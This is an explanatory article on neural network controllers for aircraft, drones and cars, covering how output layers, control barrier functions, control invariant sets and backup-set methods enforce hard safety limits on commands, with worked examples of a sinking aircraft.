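# Neural Network Controllers in Safety-Critical Systems and Hard Constraints on Their Outputs

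## Neural controllers and why training alone does not keep them safe

A neural network controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical system, such as an aircraft's speed and heading, into a command for that system or advice for its pilot. Engineers have flown neural networks in aircraft control systems since 1999, and neural network controllers now race drones as fast as human champions. Training makes a network's commands good on average, but some input may still produce a command that breaks a safety rule. Where one such command can destroy an aircraft, engineers want a guarantee that covers every input.

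All of these controllers work in a feedback loop. In a car's cruise control, for example, a sensor measures the speed, the controller compares it with the speed the driver set, and the throttle opens or closes to shrink the difference. This cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers write *x* for the state of the system (the numbers that describe its present condition, such as position and velocity) and *u* for the command. The equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u describes the motion of many vehicles, where f gives the rate at which the state changes with no command and g gives the effect of each command on that rate. A controller is a rule that assigns a *u* to every *x*. Each command helps determine the next state, so an error also changes the state to which the controller must respond next.

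A neural network can serve as such a rule. It passes the measurements through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights until some measure of error on a set of examples is small. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct neural control, in which the network outputs the command, from indirect neural control, in which the network estimates unknown parts of the system (such as f and g) and a conventional formula computes the command from the estimates. Limits on the network's output matter most in direct control, because the output may go straight to the actuators.

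### How a network becomes a controller

One way to train a neural controller is to have it imitate a controller that works but runs too slowly, usually one based on model predictive control. At every step, model predictive control searches for the sequence of commands that minimises a predicted objective over a short horizon, applies only the first command, and then searches again. Much of its appeal is that the search can include limits on states and commands, but searching takes time. Engineers therefore run the slow controller in advance on a large number of states, record the first command each time, and train a network to reproduce that command from the state, typically by minimising the mean squared error. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, dates the revival of this simple approach to around 2018 and places it among the methods without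 guarantees.

Engineers train a network to copy a predictive controller because the network computes its output faster. In *The Mini Wheelbot*, Hose, Weisgerber and Trimpe (2025) built a 13-centimetre robot that balances on a single wheel and designed a predictive controller to steer it. They then trained a network to imitate that controller, which avoided running its slow search while the robot moved. The robot could drive around on a user's keyboard commands, a first for its type. Karg and Lucia (2018) gave the approach theoretical support in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, showing that for linear systems a large enough network can represent the predictive controller's rule exactly. Their result shows that such a network exists, but training may well produce a different one.

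Reinforcement learning needs no expert to copy. The network issues commands, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the results. Training then shifts the weights towards commands that lead to more reward over time. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone-racing network outputs a total thrust and a set of turning rates, which a simpler controller on the drone tracks. The researchers moved the network from simulation to real flight without further tuning, and its best lap took 5.10 seconds, against 5.19 for a champion-level human pilot. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), autonomous drones first beat human champions in 2023.

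Developers have since tested AI agents on full-size aircraft, though more cautiously. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can take back control with a switch. *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Saab has flown its own agent on a Gripen E fighter in trials of combat beyond visual range. Neither announcement explains how the agent was trained, so these flights are stronger evidence of demand for learned control than of any particular method.

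A network can also serve as a compressed version of a large table. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers scored each of the five advisories in 120 million encounter situations. The resulting table fills over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the scores and cut the storage by a factor of 1,000.

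Memory is perhaps the weakest of the reasons for wanting a neural controller (speed, memory, performance). Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, stored the advisories exactly, without a network, in under 3 megabytes per table. Their networks took about 0.5 megabytes, but at least 65 megabytes with the pieces of table needed to correct the networks' errors. However, the exact version drops the scores, which the system needs when several aircraft approach at once.

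### Why a low average error is not enough

A controller that issues 50 commands a second issues 180,000 an hour. If one in 100,000 is dangerously wrong, the controller issues almost two dangerous commands per flight hour, even though its average error would be very low. Not every wrong command causes an accident, since the next one often corrects it. But the average error gives no information about how large the worst error is or where it occurs.

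The collision-avoidance networks were least accurate in the states where a manoeuvre is necessary. When Julian and colleagues trained with ordinary squared error, the network approximated the table's scores well but reproduced its turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error is enough to swap them. A loss function that penalised such swaps more heavily raised the figure to 90–94%. Boniol and colleagues tested five widely used research networks and found that they matched the table on 92–99% of the states where no manoeuvre is necessary, but on only 57–70% of the states where one is. The no-manoeuvre states take up a large part of the table, so a single overall accuracy would have hidden most of this gap. A mismatch does not necessarily lead to a collision, and in simulation Julian and colleagues' network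 did better than the table on most measures.

Adding test cases helps only up to a point. Ten values for each of six measurements already make a million combinations, and the inputs between those values remain untested. The theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function does not guarantee that a network will obey a rule either. Min and Azizan (2024), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, point out that an approximation can be arbitrarily close to a function that obeys a rule and still break the rule, especially where the function barely obeys it. Good controllers often operate at a limit. If the best braking command is also the weakest one permitted, any error toward weaker braking is a violation.

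Inputs in service also differ from those in training, partly because of the feedback loop. Vijayasri Mohan Kumar (2022) notes in *Modelling Controllers for Cyber Physical Systems Using Neural Networks* that control data violate the usual assumption in training theory that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A network that imitates an expert trains on states that the expert's commands produced. In use, its own small errors move the system into slightly different states, where it has seen fewer examples and tends to err more. The DAgger method addresses this by running the network, recording the expert's answer in the states the network reaches, and retraining on the enlarged set. This narrows the gap, but the set of examples remains finite.

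The other cause is that the aircraft or its surroundings change. Emami and colleagues describe the longest early test of neural flight control, which NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 on a modified F-15B. In the second phase, a network that adapted during flight added its correction to a conventional controller. The network improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. When the control surfaces had faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations caused by the interaction between pilot and aircraft. Later refinements brought clear gains, but NASA was still concerned about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions, and made validation and verification a main aim of its next project. Unfamiliar conditions are also a problem for fixed networks, but this network's weights changed in flight, which added another source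 of unpredictability.

### Penalties and hard limits in a curve-fitting experiment

An obvious remedy is to put the safety rule into the training objective. Suppose that a function *g* is positive whenever an output breaks the rule. Training then minimises

error + λ · Σ max(0, g)²,

where the sum runs over the training examples and the number λ sets the price of a violation. This is a soft constraint: it discourages violations without excluding them. A hard constraint is a rule that every output satisfies by construction, whatever the weights.

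Min and Azizan compared the two on a one-dimensional problem. A network had to learn a curve with values between −2 and 5 over inputs from −2 to 2. Its output had to stay above a given line in some stretches of the input range and below one in others. The true curve obeyed all these limits. They tested a plain network, the same network with penalties, and HardNet, which is the same network with an added output layer that replaces any forbidden value with the nearest permitted one. They trained the networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then checked 401 points across the whole range. In a second version, the training points covered the whole range.

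| Network | Largest violation, trained on part of the range | Mean squared error | Largest violation, trained on the whole range | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.16 | 1.85 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| With penalties | 3.70 | 2.36 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| With output layer | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 |

The penalties did not help in the first version because training computes them only at the training points, and none of those lay beyond 1.2 in either direction. Within the sampled range, the examples already obeyed the limits, so a network that fitted them well incurred almost no penalty.

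I find the second version more informative for control, because missing data cannot explain its violations. Average errors were tiny, but the plain and penalised networks still broke a limit by about a tenth of the curve's full height. Some violation was almost inevitable, because the limits on either side meet at the inputs −1, 0 and 1 and leave a continuous curve exactly one permitted value there, which an ordinary network will almost never hit.

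 The zero in the bottom row follows from the layer's formula, so the experiment confirms it more than discovers it.

In the first version, the output layer cut the mean squared error from 1.85 to 0.16, mostly because the limits provided information about the curve where there was no data. With data everywhere, the constrained network was slightly less accurate than the plain one. It also took about six times as long to evaluate, though still under a millisecond for the whole test set. The problem has only one input, one output and no feedback loop. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which builds limits into larger networks, also finds that penalties can work well in practice but give no hard guarantee, especially with little data or unfamiliar inputs.

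### Verify, filter or build in

Formal verification checks a network after training, without changing how it is trained. A verifier tries to prove that a property, such as the output staying below some limit, holds for every input in a region. For a property of single outputs, it needs the network's weights, the region and the property. For a property of whole trajectories, such as two aircraft never colliding, it also needs a model of how the aircraft move. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) took up the ACAS Xu networks because they lacked a proof of this second kind. Min and Azizan describe a trade-off between tools that can always determine whether a property holds but have not scaled to practical networks, and faster approximate tools that often fail to prove true properties. When a property is false, the engineer still has to repair the network and verify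 it again.

A runtime safety filter sits between the network and the actuators, checks each command, and changes any that would be unsafe. It can treat the network as a black box, so it also suits a network that is too large to verify or that engineers retrain every month. It does need information about the physical system: the current state, a model of what a command will do, and either a backup controller or a control invariant set, which is a set of states that the system can always stay within by using permitted commands. The pilot with the switch in DARPA's F-16 does a comparable job by judgement. The main objection concerns performance, because a network trained without the filter may have learned to give commands that the filter overrides. Zhao and colleagues warn that such after-the-fact correction can be suboptimal.

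An output layer moves the correction inside the network. Because the layer is differentiable, training can run through it, and the weights adjust to the commands that will actually reach the system. The layer needs the limit as an explicit formula in the current input, and at least one permitted output for every input. For a rule about the command itself, such as a maximum rudder angle, the formula is trivial. A rule about the state, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, takes more work. Min and Azizan translate it with a control barrier function *h*, which is non-negative inside a safe set of states, and require every command to satisfy

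∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

where α is a positive constant. In words, the safety margin *h* may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. The functions f and g from the equation of motion appear in this limit, so the designer has to know them. If they are wrong, the layer will still enforce the formula on every command, and the vehicle may still hit the obstacle.

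## Which sets of states and commands count as safe

A barrier condition can protect an aircraft only if the function *h* defines the right set of states, and finding such a function is usually harder than enforcing the condition. Part of the difficulty is that engineers use "safe set" to mean different things. The state constraint set contains the states that currently break no rule. A control invariant set is one that the system can always stay within. The set of permitted commands contains those that will keep the system in a control invariant set from its current state, so this set changes with the state.

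### A sinking aircraft

Suppose an aircraft must stay above a floor, such as a minimum altitude over terrain. Let *d* be its height above the floor and *v* its sink speed. The command *u* is an upward acceleration between 0 and *a* = 5 m/s², so ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u. If the aircraft is sinking at 20 m/s and pulls up as hard as it can, it stops sinking after 4 seconds. Its average sink speed over that time is 10 m/s, so it loses 40 m. In general, the height lost is v²/(2a).

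At 30 m above the floor and sinking at 20 m/s, the aircraft satisfies the altitude constraint but can no longer avoid violating it. Even if it slows its descent at the full 5 m/s², it reaches the floor two seconds later, still sinking at 10 m/s. An alarm that checked only the altitude would not sound at 30 m. At 50 m, with the same sink rate, the aircraft can level off with 10 m to spare. Both states are in the state constraint set, d ≥ 0, but only the state at 50 m is in the control invariant set, d ≥ v²/(2a).

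*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of invariance. For a fixed controller, a set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. A set is control invariant if at least one controller, using only available commands, makes it forward invariant. The set d ≥ v²/(2a) is forward invariant under a controller that always pulls up fully until the aircraft is level, but not under one that always outputs zero, because the aircraft keeps sinking. The set is control invariant regardless of which controller is in use, because the first one makes it forward invariant.

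Sometimes the state constraint set is already control invariant. The same researchers model an aircraft's load factor (the g-force on the pilot) as following its command with a short lag and no overshoot. In that model, keeping the command between two limits also keeps the load factor between them. A set defined only by altitude limits is not control invariant, because the aircraft's momentum keeps it climbing or descending after the command changes.

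### From a set of states to a limit on the command

Nagumo proved in the 1940s that if *h* is smooth and its gradient is not zero on the boundary, the set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every boundary point. This condition applies only at the boundary, so a controller built directly on it could do nothing until the state reached the boundary and then switch abruptly to a full correction. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that methods of this type produce discontinuous commands, which may chatter back and forth.

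Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the set would be far too strict. For the aircraft, take h = d − v²/(2a), the height it would have left after a full pull-up. Differentiating gives

ḣ = −v + vu/a.

While the aircraft sinks, this is negative for every command except u = a, where it is zero. The aircraft would therefore have to pull up at full strength whenever it was sinking, even at 10,000 m.

The control barrier function condition, ḣ ≥ −αh, is a compromise between these two extremes. Substituting ḣ gives −v + vu/a ≥ −αh, and solving for *u* gives

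u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

At 50 m the margin *h* is 10 m. With α = 1 per second, the aircraft must accelerate upward at 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s² or more. The table gives the results of the same formula at other heights, with a sink speed of 20 m/s throughout.

| Height above the floor | Margin *h* | Lower limit on *u* from the formula | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 0 to 5 m/s² |
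| 50 m | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 to 5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | 3.75 m/s² | 3.75 to 5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | exactly 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −10 m | 7.5 m/s² | none |

If the aircraft starts at 50 m and always uses the weakest permitted command, the margin decays as 10e^(−t) metres. The acceleration rises from 2.5 m/s² to about 4.7 m/s² over almost four seconds, then falls as the aircraft levels off less than a metre above the floor.

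The constant α determines how early the correction begins, but not which states are safe. At this sink speed, the limit starts to restrict the controller at 80 m for α = 0.5, at 60 m for α = 1 and at 50 m for α = 2. A small α gives gentle, early corrections but restricts the controller more often. With a large α, the controller is unrestricted for longer but needs a sharper pull-up, which leaves less room for errors in the model.

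### The general condition and why it is linear

For any system of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule splits ḣ into a part that the command cannot change, ∇h(x)·f(x), and a part proportional to the command, ∇h(x)·g(x)u. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call *h* a control barrier function if, at every state in the region of interest,

sup over u in U of [∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

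Here U is the set of commands the actuators can deliver, and α may be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, the simplest being multiplication by a constant, as above. The supremum is the largest value any available command can achieve, so the definition requires at least one available command to satisfy the inequality. A designer can easily write down a function *h* and start enforcing the inequality without checking that such a command exists.

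The main theorem is that any controller that always picks a permitted command keeps the set *h* ≥ 0 forward invariant. It assumes that the gradient of *h* is not zero on the boundary and that the controller is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the command never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in state. The converse also holds for closed and bounded sets. If some controller can keep the system in such a set, then *h* meets the definition for some α, so in principle the condition excludes no such set that a controller could protect.

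The condition also forces *h* to increase where *h* is negative, so if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the set, the system returns to it. This works only if the actuators are strong enough. The aircraft at 30 m would need an acceleration of 7.5 m/s² but can produce only 5 m/s².

The controller measures the state before it chooses a command, so the gradient, f, g and *h* all have known values. The condition then reduces to p·u ≥ q, where the vector *p* and the number *q* are also known. This is linear in *u* even if the set of states has a curved boundary. The aircraft's set is bounded by a parabola, for example, but the limit on its command is a lower bound. With two commands, the permitted pairs lie on one side of a straight line, and a second rule adds a second line. The permitted command nearest to the network's output is then easy to calculate.

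Whether the condition is linear in u depends on the equation of motion. If the command were the speed of a rotor whose lift grows with the square of that speed, the condition would contain u². A designer can often avoid this by treating the lift as the command and converting it to a rotor speed afterwards.

### When the command does not appear in the condition

The aircraft's height, h = d, would not work as the function because its derivative, −v, does not contain the command *u*. The condition −v ≥ −αd is then true or false at each moment whatever the controller does, so it cannot limit the command. The relative degree of *h* is the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears, which is two for height here. Most rules about position have the same problem, because a force changes position only by changing velocity first.

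Min and Azizan met it when they tested their output layer on a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot. The state consists of two position coordinates, the heading, the speed and the turning rate, and the commands are a linear and an angular acceleration. The robot has to avoid elliptical obstacles. A natural function, h_ellipse, is zero on the edge of the ellipse and grows with distance from it. It depends only on position and heading, so its derivative involves the speed and the turning rate but neither acceleration. They replaced it with a higher-order barrier function,

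h = ḣ_ellipse + κ h_ellipse,

where κ is a positive constant. Both accelerations appear in the derivative of this function. Keeping it non-negative means that ḣ_ellipse ≥ −κ h_ellipse, so a robot that starts outside the obstacle stays outside.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues extend the idea to any relative degree with exponential control barrier functions, whose constants they choose by a standard method from linear control. The starting state must satisfy the intermediate conditions as well as the original rule, so a robot that starts clear of an obstacle but is moving towards it too fast does not qualify. They describe a simulated two-legged robot that uses these functions to walk across stepping stones. Two of the functions keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another so that it lands on the next stone.

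A higher-order function makes the command appear, but does nothing to ensure that the actuators can deliver it. For the sinking aircraft, the same recipe gives h = κd − v and the limit

u ≥ κv − α(κd − v).

With κ = α = 1, this permits u = 0 at 40 m and 20 m/s, when the aircraft already needs its full 5 m/s². At 30 m and the same speed, the condition requires 10 m/s². The formula does not include the actuator's strength, *a*. Choosing κ = 0.25 solves the problem, because the required acceleration then never exceeds 0.25 × 20 = 5 m/s². But the aircraft must then be at least 80 m up when it sinks at 20 m/s, twice the height it needs.

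### How actuator limits can leave no permitted command

Ames, Xu and colleagues found the same mismatch between formula and actuator in adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind other traffic. The rule was to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front, so they began with h = D − 1.8v, where D is the distance between the cars and v is the following car's speed. The commanded wheel force appears in the first derivative of h, and h is valid if that force is unlimited. In simulation, a car travelling at 18 m/s started 150 m behind another going 10 m/s. It kept the required distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking.

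They then rebuilt the barrier so that the car could always keep its distance within the allowed braking force. One version has a simple formula but excludes some states that are in fact safe. The other is more complicated but gives the largest safe set if one ignores rolling resistance. Their lane-keeping barrier has the same form as the aircraft's: the distance to the edge minus the square of the sideways speed divided by twice the maximum sideways acceleration.

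*h* therefore has to account for every limit on the command, including limits unrelated to the hardware. Suppose the airline wants no more than 2 m/s² for passenger comfort. At 50 m, the barrier built for 5 m/s² requires at least 2.5 m/s², so no command satisfies both rules. Rebuilding *h* with a = 2 m/s² removes the conflict, but the aircraft then needs 100 m to stop sinking. Rules about states can conflict in the same way. A driver may be able to avoid the car in front by braking or the car behind by not braking, but not both. Singletary and colleagues combine several rules by taking the minimum of their safety functions, then look for one control invariant set in which all the rules hold.

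An output layer cannot supply a permitted command where none exists. If the layer enforces only the lower limit, it will output 7.5 m/s² at 30 m, the actuator will deliver 5, and the aircraft will drop below the floor even though the network's output satisfied its constraint. If the layer also enforces the actuator's limit, there is no valid command for it to return. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026), which presents an output layer for more complicated sets, recommends pairing the network with a backup policy for such cases. But it is better to start inside a control invariant set, where a permitted command always exists.

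### Computing the largest control invariant set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the most general way to find one. It gives each state a value, the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it uses the best possible commands from then on. The states with a non-negative value form the largest control invariant set inside the state constraint set. For the sinking aircraft, the best plan is a full pull-up, and the value is d − v²/(2a), the same function as before.

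In most problems no such formula exists, and engineers solve a partial differential equation numerically, usually on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid for the sinking aircraft has 10,000 values. Singletary and colleagues use an aircraft model with eight state variables and a quadrotor model with thirteen. The grid for their aircraft model would have 10¹⁶ values, which take up about 40 petabytes at four bytes each. They say that solvers have become more efficient, but that this "curse of dimensionality" still makes the method impractical for high-dimensional systems.

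If f and g are polynomials, one can instead search for a polynomial *h*. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and software can search for such polynomials efficiently. Ames, Coogan and colleagues express the conditions for a valid barrier in this way. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the search has to alternate between two groups, fixing one while it solves for the other. The resulting set may be smaller than the largest possible one.

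### Polyhedra and unions of polyhedra

A computer can store a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, as a list of linear inequalities. To find a control invariant set in this form, one starts with the state constraint set, keeps only the states from which some command leads back into the set at the next time step, and repeats until a round removes no states. If the equation of motion is linear or piecewise linear, each round produces a polyhedron or a union of several.

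A polygon that approximates the aircraft's true safe set must lie inside that set, and the aircraft must be able to stay within the polygon. The region d ≥ 2v, for example, lies inside the true set for sink speeds up to 20 m/s, and at 20 m/s both require 40 m. But a full pull-up from that point brings the aircraft to 10 m at 10 m/s, which is safe but outside the region. To keep the aircraft inside, each face must have a slope of at least v/a at the highest sink speed it covers. With one sloping face for all speeds up to 20 m/s, the aircraft needs 80 m at 20 m/s, as it did with the higher-order barrier. Two faces of equal width in speed reduce this to 60 m, and four reduce it to 50 m. More faces bring the requirement closer to the true 40 m, but each adds another inequality to store and check.

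Chung and Kousik derive the permitted commands from such a set without a barrier function. They compute every pair of state and command that leads into the set at the next step, then fix the state at its measured value, which is called slicing. For example, with one-second steps, the aircraft's next height is d − v + u/2 and its next sink speed is v − u. If the set is d ≥ 4v, a permitted pair must satisfy d − v + u/2 ≥ 4(v − u). At a height of 80 m and a sink speed of 20 m/s, the permitted commands are those with u ≥ 4.4 m/s².

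A union of polyhedra is necessary when the safe options are separate. A drone heading for a tower can pass on the left or on the right, but any single polyhedron that contains both commands also contains their average, which steers the drone into the tower. The number of polyhedra in the union can grow quickly, and Chung and Kousik note that control invariant sets in this form are so hard to obtain that such methods are limited to simple systems for now.

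### Learned value functions and their errors

A neural network can also learn the value function from simulated experience, which avoids the grid, but errors in the learned function become errors in the set. The set must exclude every state that breaks a rule, and every state in it must have a command that keeps the system in the set. An approximation can fail either requirement, most likely near the set's boundary. An output layer that changes commands as little as possible tends to keep the system near that boundary.

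Chung and Kousik measured the effect on a double integrator, a system with a position, a velocity and a commanded acceleration, like the sinking aircraft. They ran a controller for ten steps from each of 3,000 starting points in the learned set, with an output layer enforcing the learned condition. With an unverified value function, 0.667% of the trajectories broke the safety rule and 0.167% reached a state with no permitted command. There were no failures with two verified value functions. The layer was the same in each case, so the failures came from the set. They suggest that the unverified version is usable where a failure rate of about 1% is tolerable, which excludes most uses in aviation.

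One way to verify a value function is to search for counterexamples, retrain the network on any that are found, and then check the whole region with an optimiser. An earlier version of this procedure also retrained on false alarms, which shrank the verified set unnecessarily. Checking first whether each counterexample was real made the verified set three times as large and reduced the rounds of retraining from 444 to 113. Verification is still slow in higher dimensions, and correcting the network at one state may make it wrong at another. Even for a two-variable system, the learned sets consisted of 5,325 to 13,251 polyhedra.

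### The backup-set method

The backup-set method avoids computing a large set in advance, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) stresses as an advantage. The designer supplies a backup controller and a small backup set of states that is forward invariant under that controller. While the system runs, a computer repeatedly simulates the backup controller from the current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated trajectory breaks no rule and reaches the backup set within T seconds.

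Singletary and colleagues write this as

h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) },

where φ_b(θ, x) is the state that the backup controller reaches from *x* after θ seconds. The function *h* is non-negative where the system breaks no rule, and h_b is non-negative in the backup set. The theorem behind the method is that the states with h_I ≥ 0 form a control invariant set inside the state constraint set, provided that the functions and the controller are Lipschitz continuous. The reason is fairly simple. From any such state, the backup controller reaches the backup set without breaking a rule and then stays there for good. Every state along the way passes the same test, so the system never leaves the larger set.

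For the sinking aircraft, the backup controller pulls up at 5 m/s² until the aircraft is level, then holds the altitude. The region d ≥ 4v can serve as the backup set, since a full pull-up never leaves it at sink speeds up to 20 m/s. So h = d and h_b = d − 4v. Take T = 4 seconds. From 50 m, the simulated aircraft ends up level at 10 m, which is also its lowest point, and h_I = 10. From 30 m it would end 10 m below the floor, and h_I = −10. These are the values that d − v²/(2a) gave, but now they come from a simulation. (Strictly, the controller should ease off smoothly as the sink speed approaches zero. Doing so over the last 1 m/s costs about 10 cm of height.)

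The method enlarges the crude set, which required a height of 80 m at 20 m/s, to the largest possible one, which requires 40 m. A shorter simulation enlarges it less. With T = 3 seconds, the aircraft that started at 50 m is still sinking at 5 m/s at a height of 12.5 m. This is outside the backup set, so the test rejects the starting state even though it is safe. For T up to 4 seconds, the minimum height the test accepts at 20 m/s is 80 − 2.5T² metres.

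Inside the resulting set, at least one permitted command within the actuator limits always exists, because the backup controller issues only commands that the actuators can deliver. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) presents this as the main advantage over ordinary barrier functions. The controller need not carry out the backup manoeuvre, as long as the manoeuvre remains available.

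The size of the set depends on the backup manoeuvre. If the aircraft's backup controller used only 2.5 m/s², the aircraft would need 80 m to stop sinking, and the simulation could not show that starting any lower was safe. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) compared the method with Hamilton–Jacobi and sum-of-squares calculations and found that, in many practical problems, a good backup policy produces a set close to the largest control invariant set.

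The designer still has to find a backup set and a matching controller, which *Braking within Barriers* (2025) describes as the method's primary challenge. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) notes, though, that finding a small control invariant set is considerably easier than checking whether a given large set is control invariant. A common choice is a small region around a steady condition, such as hovering, with a simple controller that returns the system to that condition. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) starts from such a pair and uses polynomials to compute a larger backup set and a controller that keeps the system inside it.

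The computer also has to run the simulation at every control step. Using h_I as a barrier function requires its gradient too, which means working out how the simulated trajectory would change if the current state were slightly different. This takes a lot of computation for systems with many state variables. Singletary and colleagues therefore used a filter that needs only the value of h_I, and flew it on a modified F-16 with a level 180-degree turn as the backup manoeuvre.

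## What has been proved about output layers with a closed formula

At any state, a barrier condition is a linear limit on the command, p·u ≥ q. The simplest output layers enforce such limits with a closed formula, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with no search. Evaluating the formula takes about the same time for every input, and a few lines of algebra can prove that its result obeys the limits.

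### One linear constraint

Let *f* be the network's raw output, *y* the output after the layer, and a·y ≤ b the constraint. The vector *a* and the number *b* may change with the input. (The limit p·u ≥ q has this form with a = −p and b = −q.) If *f* already obeys the constraint, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise a·f exceeds *b* by some amount *v*, and the layer has to add a correction *d* that lowers a·f by at least *v*. A correction of length ‖d‖ can lower it by at most ‖a‖‖d‖, so the correction must be at least v/‖a‖ long. It can be exactly that short only if it points straight against *a*, at right angles to the boundary. The nearest permitted output is therefore

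y = f − a · max(0, a·f − b) / ‖a‖².

Min and Azizan give an example with one input *x* and two outputs, in which the first output must be at least *x* times the second. At *x* = 1, a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The raw output (3, 5) gives a·f = 2, and ‖a‖² is also 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) once and returns (4, 4). For the sinking aircraft at 50 m, the formula raises any command below 2.5 m/s² to 2.5 m/s².

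The formula requires *a* to be non-zero, so it cannot help when the command is missing from the barrier condition.

Control researchers used this formula before HardNet. Min and Azizan trace it to Kolter and Manek (2019), who trained networks to model stable physical systems, and to later work on stabilising controllers. There, the constraint forced a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity, to keep decreasing. The networks learned well in practice, but no theory explained why the layer did not limit what they could learn. The formula could also enforce only one inequality.

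### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, the nearest permitted output depends on which boundaries it lies on, and in general no simple formula gives it. HardNet-Aff, the version of HardNet for linear constraints, has a formula because it does not insist on the nearest point. Stack the vectors *a* as the rows of a matrix *A*, and give each row a lower and an upper limit, so that the constraints read bˡ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵘ. A missing limit is infinite, and two equal limits make an equality. The layer computes

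y = f + A⁺ [max(0, bˡ − Af) − max(0, Af − bᵘ)],

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of *A* and the maximum applies to each row separately.

To prove that *y* obeys the constraints, multiply both sides by *A*. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix,

Ay = Af + max(0, bˡ − Af) − max(0, Af − bᵘ).

If a row of *Af* lies between its limits, both corrections are zero and the row keeps its value. If it lies below the lower limit or above the upper one, the corresponding correction moves it exactly to that limit. Every row therefore ends up within its limits, whatever the network's weights.

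The layer preserves the value of each row that already obeys its limit, so its result is not always the nearest permitted output. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (2, −3). This breaks only the limit on y₁, so the nearest permitted output is (1, −3). But the layer also keeps the sum at −1, so it returns (1, −2), changing y₂ even though neither constraint requires it.

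If the rows are perpendicular, as with separate limits on thrust and rudder angle, the formula gives the nearest permitted output. If they are almost parallel, it can move the output much farther than necessary. For example, if y₁ + 0.1y₂ ≤ 1 replaces the second constraint and the raw output is (2, −20), the layer returns (1, −10), although the nearest permitted output is (1, −20).

Most of the extra computation comes from inverting AAᵀ, which has one row per constraint. Min and Azizan tested the layer on optimisation problems with 100 outputs, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. The layer increased the time to evaluate the test set from 0.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, and the training time from 78 to 1,344 seconds. A conventional optimiser took 1.2 seconds on the same test set and found only slightly better solutions (an average objective of −14.28 against −14.10, where lower is better).

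### When the formula applies

The step AA⁺ = I is valid only if *A* has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. *A* therefore cannot have more rows than the controller has outputs. Each row can carry two limits, so a controller with two commands can have up to four. Setting a minimum and a maximum for each command uses both rows, which leaves no row for an obstacle. *A* can also lose full row rank at particular inputs. For example, when two obstacles lie in the same direction from a robot, their rows may be parallel, and AAᵀ then has no inverse.

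The other condition is that at least one permitted output exists for every input. The sinking aircraft at 30 m violates it, because the command would have to be at least 7.5 m/s² and at most 5 m/s². For a raw command of 6 m/s², the formula gives 6 + 1.5 − 1 = 6.5 m/s², which breaks both limits. The layer gives no warning when this happens, so a designer has to prove that the case never arises or check for it while the system runs.

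*Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (2026) applies HardNet-Aff to transport flows, using equality constraints to conserve flow and inequality constraints to enforce capacity limits. It makes the same two assumptions.

### The universal approximation theorem

Min and Azizan prove that, for any continuous function that obeys the constraints and any tolerance, some network with the HardNet-Aff layer stays within that tolerance of the function at every input. This matters because a layer could satisfy every constraint by always returning the same permitted output, which would make the network useless. The theorem assumes the two conditions above. It also assumes that the set of inputs is closed and bounded, that the matrix *A* varies continuously with the input, and that the type of network used can approximate any continuous function without the layer.

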